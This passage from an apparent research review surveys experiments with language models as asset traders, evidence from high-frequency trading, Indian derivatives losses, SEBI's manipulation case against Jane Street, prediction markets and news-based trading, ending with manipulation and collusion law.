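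None of these programs predicted what people would do next or planned ahead, the abilities most important to the argument that capable traders enlarge mispricing. Corgnet and colleagues' programs would never pay more for a share than it was worth to them, so they could not have bought ahead of a crowd and helped a bubble grow. Even a program that planned ahead would have had few chances to do this in their market, because the share paid out in less than two minutes.

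Bao and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz in which a program did try to push up a share's price. It outbid people to buy 10 shares early on and sold them later. A third of the 12 traders knew exactly what the share would pay. When the share was worth little, the program still made the price less accurate, so even well-informed traders did not fully correct it. The program usually lost money, but Veiga and Vorsatz had not designed it to make a profit, so the experiment doesn't show whether a program that timed its trades well could manipulate prices profitably.

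Learning could change the other results too. People in the news experiment learned to cancel their offers in time, but the taker program kept trading the same way. A program that could learn might have looked for a new weakness.

Each market in the two experiments on arbitrage and news contained only one program. Angerer and colleagues expect competition between liquidity providers to improve prices further and leave people with more of their money. This is plausible for programs with fixed rules, but the Q-learning liquidity providers that Colliard and colleagues simulated often failed to compete.

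## Experiments with language models as traders

Unlike the fixed programs in those laboratory markets, a language model can read the instructions given to human participants, work out what an asset is worth and reason about what other traders will do. Several groups of researchers have therefore replaced people with language models in well-known experiments. All the models they used are now out of date, which matters more for some results than for others.

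### Trading a share that is always worth 14

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade a share with a constant fundamental value of 14. Each period, the share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. The fundamental value is the average dividend of 0.70 divided by 0.05, and after 30 periods the experimenters buy back every share at that price. Each trader starts with 100 in cash and four shares. They tested six models in markets of 20 copies of the same model, and ran 19 markets with people for comparison.

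Human traders produced very large bubbles, with an average price typically about 21 away from the share's fundamental value of 14. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed by only 0.7 and copies of GPT-4o by 0.9. The other four models did worse. Copies of Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, copies of Mistral Large produced a smaller bubble, and the price among copies of GPT-3.5 kept rising. Among copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price stayed well below 14 for much of the time. Henning and colleagues conclude that language models generally trade close to fundamental value. That is fair as a comparison with people, but only two of the six models priced the share almost correctly.

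Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same market with 14 models. It lasted 20 periods after three practice periods, and the instructions explicitly stated that the share was always worth exactly 14. They also ran markets with 12 copies of each of two models. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14 (the square root of the average squared gap) for some of the models.

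| Traders | Henning and colleagues, alone | Ouyang and Sui, alone | Ouyang and Sui, with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 | 10.0 |

The price in Ouyang and Sui's markets, averaged over all the models, rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell, much as it does when people trade. But even their worst model's prices were off by only about half as much as those of the people in the earlier study, so the two papers' results on people and machines differ less than their conclusions suggest.

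The two studies disagree about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which priced the share five or six times less accurately in the later study. Telling the models the share's value should have made their prices more accurate, so it can't explain the difference. Luck may be part of the reason, because identical markets can turn out very differently. When Henning and colleagues put all six of their models into one market, with four copies of each, the price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third.

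The wording of the instructions probably matters too. In Ouyang and Sui's experiments, the average price was about 17 with the ordinary instructions. It was 22.3 when every trader's instructions included an added paragraph encouraging them to chase recent price movements, and 15.4 when the added paragraph instead instructed them to give trends less weight and concentrate on fundamental value. If one paragraph can move the price that far, smaller differences between two research teams' instructions could account for a good part of the gap.

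### Why the models overpaid

The models in Ouyang and Sui's markets followed trends to varying degrees. When the price had risen by 10% in the latest period, their forecast of the return over the next ten periods was about 4 percentage points higher. They were also 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the share had gained value since they bought it. Human investors show the same tendency, which economists call the disposition effect.

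The models acted on their forecasts more readily than people do. Ouyang and Sui cite a 2021 study by Stefano Giglio and others in which human investors who expected higher returns moved surprisingly little money into shares. A language model that forecasts a rise usually buys at once. A mistaken forecast therefore affects the price sooner when models manage the money.

Each trader also wrote down its plans and observations every period, and Ouyang and Sui had another model score these notes from 0 to 1 for twenty patterns of thought. The score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it was 0.21 higher when the price was above 14, the largest difference among the twenty patterns. Such notes may not describe what actually produces a model's decisions, but the plans did predict the orders that followed. If the notes are accurate, many of the models overpaid for the same reason as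 the students who bought in the bubble game.

Pairing a bubble-prone model with a more accurate one often reduced the mispricing, as it appears to have done for GPT-4o Mini. But DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, which priced the share almost perfectly when trading only with copies of themselves, were less accurate in mixed markets, and mixed markets that included Llama 3.1 overpriced the share nearly as much as markets made up only of Llama 3.1. This is what one would expect if the traders' actions are strategic complements.

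In Henning and colleagues' mixed markets, models that priced shares accurately did not earn much more than the others. The six models finished with average portfolios between 669 and 690, while a trader who never bought or sold would have ended with about 674. GPT-4o, one of the two accurate models, finished fifth, and Mistral Large finished first. The ranking may be mostly luck because there were only three markets, but no model took much money from the others.

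### Following a private signal or following the crowd

In those markets every trader knows the value or can calculate it. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, studied a market in which traders have to infer it from private signals and from one another. They repeated a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London, but used four language models instead: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

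The asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, traders state whether they would buy, sell or do nothing if it is good and if it is bad. A computer then picks one of them to trade, and a market maker adjusts the price. Everybody sees the trade, and each trader acts once over eight rounds.

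In one version, the market maker knows that the traders have information. The price then already includes everything that earlier trades have revealed, so traders do best by always following their own signals. The language models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

In the other version, the market maker thinks there is probably no news and most trades are noise, so the price hardly moves from 50. A trader can then learn more from several purchases in a row than from the price, and can profit by copying them and ignoring a bad signal. The language models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never copied the crowd, although copying would have been the best choice in about 37% of their decisions.

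In an example from Hansen and Lee, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a good signal makes the asset worth 70 and a bad one makes it worth 30, so it would buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one. But given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 on average after a good signal and 83 after a bad one. A trader who sold at 62 after a bad signal would lose 21 on average.

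When Hansen and Lee told the models exactly when copying other people's trades was best, the models copied in 47% of decisions and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 lire, the experiment's currency. No real trader gets such advice, so the increase only measures how much the models had lost by ignoring those trades.

The lack of herding therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. These models made no arithmetic mistakes with their own signals, but they ignored what they could have learned from other traders' behaviour, much like the "cursed" investors in the model of Dou and colleagues. The professionals did not herd much either. Hansen and Lee estimate that they copied the crowd in only 5% or 6% of decisions, and one of their more common mistakes was refusing to trade at all.

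Hansen and Lee's models ignored earlier trades, while those in Ouyang and Sui's markets chased past prices. The difference probably comes from the task. Hansen and Lee's traders act once and then wait for the asset to pay out, so its later market price doesn't affect their profit. Ouyang and Sui's traders can resell in every period.

Hansen and Lee's original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. Switching to green for good and red for bad made little difference, but when they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good. An investor who relied on it would have lost money to anyone who had read the instructions. Claude 3.7, the newest of the four models, was unaffected.

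### Fifteen models in a forecasting market

In the forecasting market of Saxena and colleagues, the average of six forecasts largely determines the price. Participants get less help in this market. They are not told that the asset is worth 60, and no buyback at the end pulls the price towards that figure. The experimenters reject forecasts above 1,000, but participants learn this only if they submit one.

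The table shows results for markets with six copies of the same model, next to results for the human groups from 2008. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods.

| Forecasters | Average price | Markets with a bubble | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 430 | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 425 | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
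| Qwen3-14B | 255 | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| People | 204 | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 187 | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 145 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 0% | – | – |
| Six other models | 58 to 68 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash | 60 to 61 | 0% | – | – |

Three of the models overpriced the asset by more than people did, so the finding that language models produce smaller bubbles does not hold in every market. Their bubbles also had a different shape. With human traders, the price took about 16 periods to peak and then halved in about three. With Qwen3-14B, it rose sharply in less than seven periods and took longer to fall.

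Among the models that formed no bubbles, GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models worked out the asset's value. Most of the others, such as GPT-4o Mini, made biased forecasts but did not push the price up hard enough for a bubble to form.

Prices do not steadily improve as models become more capable. Saxena and colleagues rated each model on three tests of mathematics, science and programming, and measured how aggressively it extrapolated a rising series of prices. The bubbles came from models of middling ability that extrapolated aggressively. Such a model can fit an accelerating curve to past prices but does not estimate what the asset is worth.

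An experiment with Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. Users can switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning without changing anything else. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with the reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. When Saxena and colleagues left the reasoning off but encouraged the model to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of another 40 markets.

Some of the accurate forecasts may partly reflect memorisation, since the 2008 experiment was published and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could name it when shown the instructions. But recognising the experiment evidently wasn't enough to price the asset correctly, because o3 and GPT-4.1 also recognised it and did not forecast 60 consistently. No model could report that the human bubbles had reached nearly 1,000.

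### Six different models in one market

A real market would contain many kinds of AI trader, so Saxena and colleagues also ran a market with six different models. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always formed bubbles when they traded with copies of themselves. R1-Llama and Gemma never formed bubbles, but their forecasts were biased. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast 60 or very close to it.

Bubbles formed in 52% of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models were prone to them. In another 30% of runs the price barely moved, usually staying at or near 60, and in the remaining 18% it was unsteady without reaching bubble levels. Every run used the same models and instructions, so the difference came from chance variation in the models' answers. Saxena and colleagues changed a setting in the models to reduce this randomness, but bubbles still formed in some runs and not in others.

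In 12% of the runs, a bubble formed after the price had been fairly stable for the first 25 periods, so a regulator watching the first half of such a market would have had little reason to worry.

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, the two models that knew the value, did not hold the price down. If both had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above roughly 655, even if the other four models had all forecast the maximum of 1,000. It rose well above that in some runs, so at least one of the two had stopped forecasting 60.

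### One stronger model among five trend followers

Saxena and colleagues tested how these two models adapt by placing each in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, and repeated the experiment 15 times. Every market formed a bubble. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, one that misses by 5 earns 637, and one that misses by 7 or more earns nothing.

| Sixth forecaster | Its earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwens | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve |
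|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Like Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting the asset's value of 60 and abandoned that forecast when it earned little. But it changed gradually, first averaging the value with the trend and later just following the trend. It earned about a fifth less than the Qwen models, although it had identified the asset's value and they had not. Its cautious forecasts reduced its earnings but also slowed the bubble, which made the market a little steadier.

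Gemini-3-Flash switched sooner to predicting the other traders' forecasts, and earned 38% more than the Qwens and 67% more than GPT-5 Mini. The price rose slightly faster and fell considerably faster than in a market of six Qwens.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a capable language model may find it more profitable to ride a mispricing than to correct it, but the evidence is limited. The figures describe how quickly bubbles grew and burst, not how far the price was from 60 on average, and a bubble that collapses sooner could mean less mispricing overall. Gemini-3-Flash also referred to the pricing formula, which is not in the instructions, so some of its advantage came from having learnt about the experiment in training. Saxena and colleagues compare this to an experienced trader using past knowledge. That seems reasonable, but a model would not have read the rules of a new market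 in advance.

Gemini-3-Flash earned 535.5 points, only about 41% of the maximum, so it often misjudged its five opponents, even though they were all copies of one model. Each Qwen earned about 18 fewer points per period, or 4% less, when Gemini-3-Flash was present instead of GPT-5 Mini.

### What people expect from language models

People may change their behaviour when they know they face a language model. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students in Edinburgh play the two-thirds version of the guessing game for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

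The average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against the language models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 on average. The share who chose 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4% against students to 15% against the models. Four of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models were among the 17% of participants who had shown the strongest strategic reasoning in other tasks.

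When asked to explain their choice, six of the 11 wrote that the models could reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. This expectation is odd because the group wins £3 in total whatever it does.

The students had overestimated their opponents, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. Every number from 0 to 49 wins against two guesses of 50, so the misjudgement did the students no harm. In a market, a similar misjudgement might lose money. An investor who assumed that AI traders keep prices close to value could pay 80 for a share worth 60 because copies of a trend-following model had pushed the price up.

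The students always played against people first, so some of the change may come from having more time to think about the game. In the three sessions where they had played several versions before the relevant game, the difference between the averages shrank to about 4 and could be due to chance. Students still chose 0 about three times as often against the models as against people.

If people expect AI traders to be rational, they should be less willing to buy an overpriced asset in the hope of reselling it. This would fit with Farjam and Kirchkamp's experiment, which found smaller bubbles when people merely thought a program might be trading.

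### Newer models and mixed markets

Newer models have often priced assets better than their predecessors. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the typical gap between price and value fell from 10.7 for Llama 3.1 to 0.2 for Llama 3.3, and from 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the forecasting market, bubbles formed with o3 but not with the later GPT-5 Mini. Several newer models did worse, however. The gap in Ouyang and Sui's markets rose from 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 0.2 for Llama 3.3 to 2.9 for Llama 4 Maverick. In the forecasting market, bubbles formed with both Qwen3 models but not with the older Qwen2.5.

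Models much stronger than these are now available, and they can surely calculate the asset's value by dividing its dividend by the interest rate. They would probably price it correctly when trading with copies of themselves. But they might not do so in a market with weaker traders, since Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both knew the correct value and still ended up following the trend. Ouyang and Sui also cite a 2026 study by Álvaro Cartea and others, in which language models that reasoned for longer took part in bubbles less often but still did so sometimes. If the newest models are better at predicting other traders, they could behave more like Gemini-3-Flash. Shimao's comparison of forecasts included a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but did not test how it trades with others.

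Markets with both people and language models would be the most useful test, and Ouyang and Sui leave them as an open question. Hansen and Lee used the decisions of the professionals and language models in their experiment to simulate 100 rounds of trading in markets of only people, only models, and half of each.

In the version where following one's own signal is always best, prices approached the true value quickly when the models traded, even if half of the traders were people, and more slowly when only people traded. In the other version, models that had been told when to copy others brought the price to the true value faster than any other traders in most simulated markets. In a few markets, however, the copying started from wrong signals, and the price ended up almost 100 away from the true value.

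The simulation assumes that people and models behave exactly as they did when they traded separately. It doesn't allow for people becoming more cautious when they face AI, as some of the Edinburgh students did, or for the models learning to predict the people, as Gemini-3-Flash learned to predict the Qwens.

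## Evidence from real markets

Researchers who study real markets usually don't know what an asset is worth or which traders are programs. They can still measure how prices move after certain firms trade, and sometimes which traders profit.

### High-frequency trading

High-frequency firms have traded alongside ordinary investors for about two decades. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan studied 120 American stocks, using Nasdaq records that marked the trades of 26 such firms. They split price changes into a lasting part, which reflects information, and a temporary part, which reverses. If a stock jumps from $60 to $61 and then settles at $60.40, the lasting part is $0.40 and the temporary part is $0.60.

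When the firms accepted other traders' offers, they tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary ones, even on the most volatile days. This made prices more accurate. But their trades predicted prices only a few seconds ahead, so the study is weak evidence about mispricing that lasts for months.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the cost of sniping using London Stock Exchange records. Unlike ordinary trading data, these records include orders that arrived too late, so the researchers could see when several firms had raced for the same offer. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race per minute, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and losses.

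The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price step. Altogether, the races cost investors about 0.005% of the value they traded, or 50p on £10,000 of shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper, and that races in the world's stock markets are worth around $5 billion a year.

Some of the price accuracy that Brogaard and colleagues found may come from these races, because a sniper buys just before a lasting rise that would have happened anyway. Both studies can therefore be right. Fast traders make prices slightly more accurate but impose a small cost on everyone else, as in Taiwan after it switched to continuous trading.

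### What individuals lose in Indian index options

Ordinary people lose far more in India's index options. An index call option pays out if a share index is above a set level on the day the option expires, and a put option pays out if the index is below it. Apart from fees and taxes, whatever one trader gains another loses.

India's market regulator, SEBI (2024), found that 93% of individuals who traded share and index derivatives lost money over the three years to March 2024. Together they lost more than 1.8 trillion rupees. In the final year, before costs, firms trading their own money gained about 330 billion rupees and foreign investors gained about 280 billion, while individuals and other traders lost about 610 billion. More than 95% of each winning group's profits came from algorithmic trading.

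Tiwari reported that individuals' losses after costs rose from 748 billion rupees in that year to about 1.06 trillion in the next. SEBI then tightened its rules. According to Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*, the number of active individual traders fell from 9.8 million to 7.9 million in the year to March 2026, and 87.7% of them lost money. Their total loss fell to 917 billion rupees because there were fewer traders, though the average loss rose slightly, to about 117,000 rupees. About 90% of people who kept trading after losing money two years in a row lost again.

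These figures are good evidence of who loses money to whom, but not of whether option prices were accurate. Someone who buys fairly priced options every week still loses the spread and the fees. The word "algorithm" also covers everything from a neural network to a program that splits a large order into small ones.

### The case against Jane Street

SEBI claims that Jane Street, an American company that trades with its own money in 45 countries, did distort prices. On 3 July 2025 SEBI temporarily barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market and seized 48.4 billion rupees (about $503 million) of allegedly illegal gains. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order, which describes the trades in detail.

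SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, a day when options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, expired. The index opened about 3% lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the banks' shares and futures (contracts to buy shares later at a price agreed now). Meanwhile, it bought puts and sold calls, together a bet of 321 billion rupees that the index would fall. In the afternoon it sold nearly all the shares and futures it had bought that morning.

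SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held the index up, making calls too expensive and puts too cheap while Jane Street was selling calls and buying puts. With these positions, each 1% fall in the index would cost the firm about 0.4 billion rupees on the shares and futures and earn it about 3.2 billion on the options. Trading in the options that day was 353 times as large as trading in the shares themselves, counting each option as the amount of shares it stands in for. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, and most had no part in setting the share prices that determined the options' value.

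SEBI says that Jane Street did this on 15 days. On three others, it allegedly traded heavily near the close to move the index level that determined what its options paid. Over the 18 days it made 44.7 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on the banks' shares and futures. If SEBI is right, the case shows a gap in Friedman's argument that speculators who destabilise prices lose money. Jane Street lost money in the market it is accused of manipulating, but it made 22 times as much in another market whose prices depended on the first.

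Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that the index's shares rose or fell regardless of the firm's trading and went up when it sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also says earlier inquiries cleared it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

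SEBI's own order gives the first argument some support. ICICI Bank's shares fell from 994.20 to 987.75 rupees on the morning when Jane Street was buying them. SEBI replies that they would have fallen further without the purchases, but its measure of this is poor. It added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it. For ICICI Bank the total was +1,653 rupees, with −1,659 for everyone else, on a share worth about 990. A total like this grows whenever a trader keeps buying at the asking price. If sales at 59.90 alternate with purchases at 60.10, each purchase adds 0.20, so 100 purchases add 20 even though the price has not risen.

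Other evidence in the order is stronger. Jane Street accounted for 15% to 25% of the morning's trading in almost every share in the index. An ordinary arbitrageur who finds options overpriced relative to shares sells the options and buys about the same amount of shares, but Jane Street's bet against the index was 7.3 times as large as its purchases. It also repeatedly sold the shares within hours, at a loss.

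SEBI found most of the 18 days by starting from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options. Prices will have moved in the firm's favour on such days whether or not it pushed them, so a fairer test would include days when it traded the same way and lost money. SEBI has not yet examined the remaining days.

The tribunal has not ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index. SEBI lifted the ban after the firm deposited the 48.4 billion rupees, but by early October 2026 Jane Street had not resumed trading in India. The firm is now asking for more of SEBI's records, including the names of the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI says the names are irrelevant because it does not accuse those traders of collusion. The tribunal finished hearing this dispute on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026).

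The gains SEBI alleges are less than 3% of what individuals lost on Indian derivatives in the two years to March 2025. Even if SEBI wins, most of those losses must have come from ordinary trading against better-equipped opponents.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets are easier to study because every contract eventually settles at a known value. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Researchers can check thousands of such prices against the outcomes.

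In a 2025 paper, Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied more than 300,000 contracts from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the closing date approached. But cheap contracts won too rarely to justify their prices, and people who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost over 60% of their money. At a 60% loss, a 5-cent contract that pays $1 wins only 2% of the time. As in other markets, traders who accepted posted offers lost more on average than those who posted them.

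The mispricing there is only 3 cents, which would look negligible in a table of average errors, but the buyer loses most of the stake. A market's prices can therefore be accurate enough for a newspaper to quote and still be a very bad deal for people who bet on long shots.

Some pricing errors can be spotted with arithmetic alone. If four candidates are running for an office and their contracts cost 40, 30, 15 and 10 cents, someone who buys all four pays 95 cents and is certain to receive $1. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Oriol Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders made about $40 million from such arbitrage in a single year on Polymarket, the largest crypto-based prediction market. Bots suit this work because the gaps are small and close quickly. Each purchase moves the total price back towards $1, but it does not show which candidate was underpriced. Similarly,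 the arbitrage programs in the twin-share experiment aligned two prices without making both of them right.

### Trading on news

Language models may be able to correct prices more usefully by reading news faster or better than investors do. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 rate headlines about 4,123 American companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after its training data ended, so the model could not have memorised what happened next.

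Portfolios built from the model's ratings of overnight headlines moved in the predicted direction on about 93% of days. Nobody could have earned this return, because prices had already moved by the time the market opened. But prices then kept drifting the same way for a day or two, especially after bad news and for small companies. Buying the shares with good ratings and short selling those with bad ones earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Smaller and older models mostly failed to predict the drift.

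The drift was strongest after news that takes some interpretation, such as insiders' trades in their own company's shares. There was hardly any drift after earnings reports and drug trial results, because investors had already reacted correctly. A trader who buys on good news before the drift ends pushes the price towards fundamental value, so this is good evidence that AI can correct some mispricing.

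Trading costs make the profit harder to keep. A strategy that replaces all its positions every day makes four trades for each pair of shares, so costs of about 0.085% per trade would use up the whole 0.34%. Small shares often cost more than that to trade. Lopez-Lira and Tang accept that only traders with very low costs, such as professional market makers, could exploit the pattern.

The strategy also became less profitable over time. Its Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices became more efficient as more investors used language models, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

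That caution is justified, because more than half of the decline came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. The later figures fit the explanation better, but a Sharpe ratio measured over five months has a standard error of about 1.5, so the fall from 2.33 to 1.22 could easily be chance.

### Betting on tomorrow's news

In the crystal-ball experiment that The Economist described, people bet on American shares and government bonds after seeing the next day's front page. Three researchers at the investment firm Elm Wealth gave four AI models the same 15 front pages, with any mention of market prices removed (Bell, Haghani and White, 2026, *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*). Each model started with $1 million and played ten times. The table also shows the strongest versions of three models.

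| Model | Bets in the right direction | Average bet on shares, as a multiple of wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard | 61% | 10.8 | $2.59 million |
| ChatGPT, standard | 54% | 6.9 | $1.47 million |
| Grok, standard | 49% | 11.9 | $0.97 million |
| Gemini, standard | 42% | 11.7 | $0.49 million |
| Claude, strongest | 68% | 5.2 | $3.34 million |
| ChatGPT, strongest | 63% | 6.1 | $2.76 million |
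| Gemini, strongest | 55% | 14.6 | $0.53 million |

Claude and ChatGPT predicted the direction of price moves about as well as six successful professional traders, who ended with $2.3 million on average. But all the models bet far too much. With a bet of 10.8 times one's wealth, a 9.3% move the wrong way loses everything, and American shares have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. The strongest Gemini model earned 8.3% a day on average but still lost almost half its money because its returns varied so much. Unlike the professionals, some of these models would have gone broke before market selection could reward what they knew.

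All four models knew the Kelly rule and used it well in a coin-betting game, but did not apply it to shares and bonds. When Bell and colleagues had them read a book on how much to invest, their bets became much smaller and all four made money, even though their guesses did not improve. This weakness seems fairly easy to fix.

The ranking is less certain than it looks. The ten games used the same 15 days, and each model made similar bets each time, so its record reflects about 30 separate bets. Random guessing would get between 41% and 59% of those right about two-thirds of the time. The days fell between 2008 and 2022, so every model had probably read about them in training. Bell and colleagues told the models to use only reasoning and general knowledge, and monitored the written reasoning of all but Grok. Models that remembered the returns would have done much better than 68%, but background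 knowledge may have helped.

### Historical tests, live contests and forecasting

Tests on past data can seriously overstate the skill of an AI trader, because the model may remember what happened. *Profit Mirage*, as described in Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that the best AI trading agents lost at least half of their performance once the test moved past the end of their training data. Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, saw the same thing in class. A strategy based on a language model "predicted" the 2023 rise of the chipmaker Nvidia almost perfectly, then failed on slightly later data.

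Live contests avoid this problem because the outcomes haven't been written about yet. In late 2025 the company Nof1 ran one called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek made a profit, and the other four models each lost roughly 30% or more. The contest was too short to distinguish skill from luck, but the large losses suggest that these models, like those in the crystal-ball test, took too much risk.

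AI has done better at forecasting events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year or so earlier, the gap was about 20 points.

The tie weakens the assumption in Dou and colleagues' model that the best people always have information that AI traders lack. But Metaculus forecasters earn points for accuracy, while traders make money only by being more accurate than the price. If many funds run equally good bots, the price will soon reflect the bots' information. People who trade against such bots without using one are most at risk, and the bots' advantage over them should be much larger than 0.26 points.

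### Which traders are AI?

None of the large studies of real markets can separate AI traders from other capable ones. The Nasdaq data identified firms by speed, SEBI's statistics cover algorithms of every kind, and Polymarket's public records show account addresses but not who or what controls them. Trading firms keep their methods secret, and an order looks the same to an exchange whether a person, a neural network or a simple program sent it.

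Many trading decisions also involve both people and AI. According to Sury, Man Group uses AI to draft reasons for trades and to find anomalies in data, while Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve every trade that its system suggests. Even a complete list of the funds that use AI would not show which of their trades came from AI.

The claims that matter most are hard to test because different causes can produce the same result. In the summer of 2025, for example, funds that buy some shares and short sell others lost about 4% in less than two months, while the market rose 8%. Sury attributes the losses to crowded computer-driven positions, and worries that funds whose AI systems rely on the same few models will crowd together even faster. But similar losses would follow if the funds had simply read the same research. Prices that stay too far from value could come from programs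 that have learned to trade less aggressively, from too few traders with money, or from honest disagreement about value.

The Jane Street case shows that knowing the trader's identity isn't enough to measure its effect on prices either. SEBI has the time, price and size of every order the firm placed, but the two still disagree about what the index would have done without those orders. To isolate the effect of AI traders, a researcher would need similar markets, only some of which AI traders can enter, or a single date on which they all arrived, like the date Taiwan changed its trading rules. AI has instead spread gradually through firms that were already the fastest and best informed.

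## What this implies for the oversight of AI traders

Supervisors have to write rules for AI traders before anybody can reliably tell which trades come from AI. Their best approach depends on which view of capable traders is right. If capable traders correct prices, supervisors should make it easy for more of them to enter the market and avoid rules that stop them from selling overpriced shares. If capable traders enlarge mispricing, supervisors should look for coordination, limit borrowing and protect people who chase rising prices. If capable traders have only a small advantage, they need few special rules, and the bigger danger is that many firms rely on the same models.

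The evidence on whether AI traders make markets more efficient varies by market. Language models can spot share prices that have reacted too slowly to news, but Gemini-3-Flash earned more by following a bubble than by forecasting the asset's value. The safest measures are therefore those that help if AI traders do harm and have few drawbacks if they don't.

### The law on manipulation and collusion

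In the United States, whether a trade counts as manipulation generally depends on its purpose. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes it illegal to raise or lower a share's price through a series of trades in order to induce others to buy or sell. Under Rule 10b-5, a broader ban on fraud, the authorities must show that a trader intended to deceive or was reckless.

The European Union's 2014 Market Abuse Regulation depends more on effects. It covers trades that are likely to send misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, whatever the trader intended, although criminal penalties still require intent. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that regulators accept.

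Collusion is harder to prove in both the United States and the EU. US competition law requires an agreement between the firms, and EU law requires an agreement or at least some contact that replaces independent decisions. Both allow firms to watch their rivals and adapt to them.

| What the programs do without any contact | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Push a price up and sell to trend followers | Illegal if someone meant to induce others to trade, or to deceive them | Can be illegal because the price is artificial |
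| All trade cautiously, so that the price moves too little | Legal | Legal |

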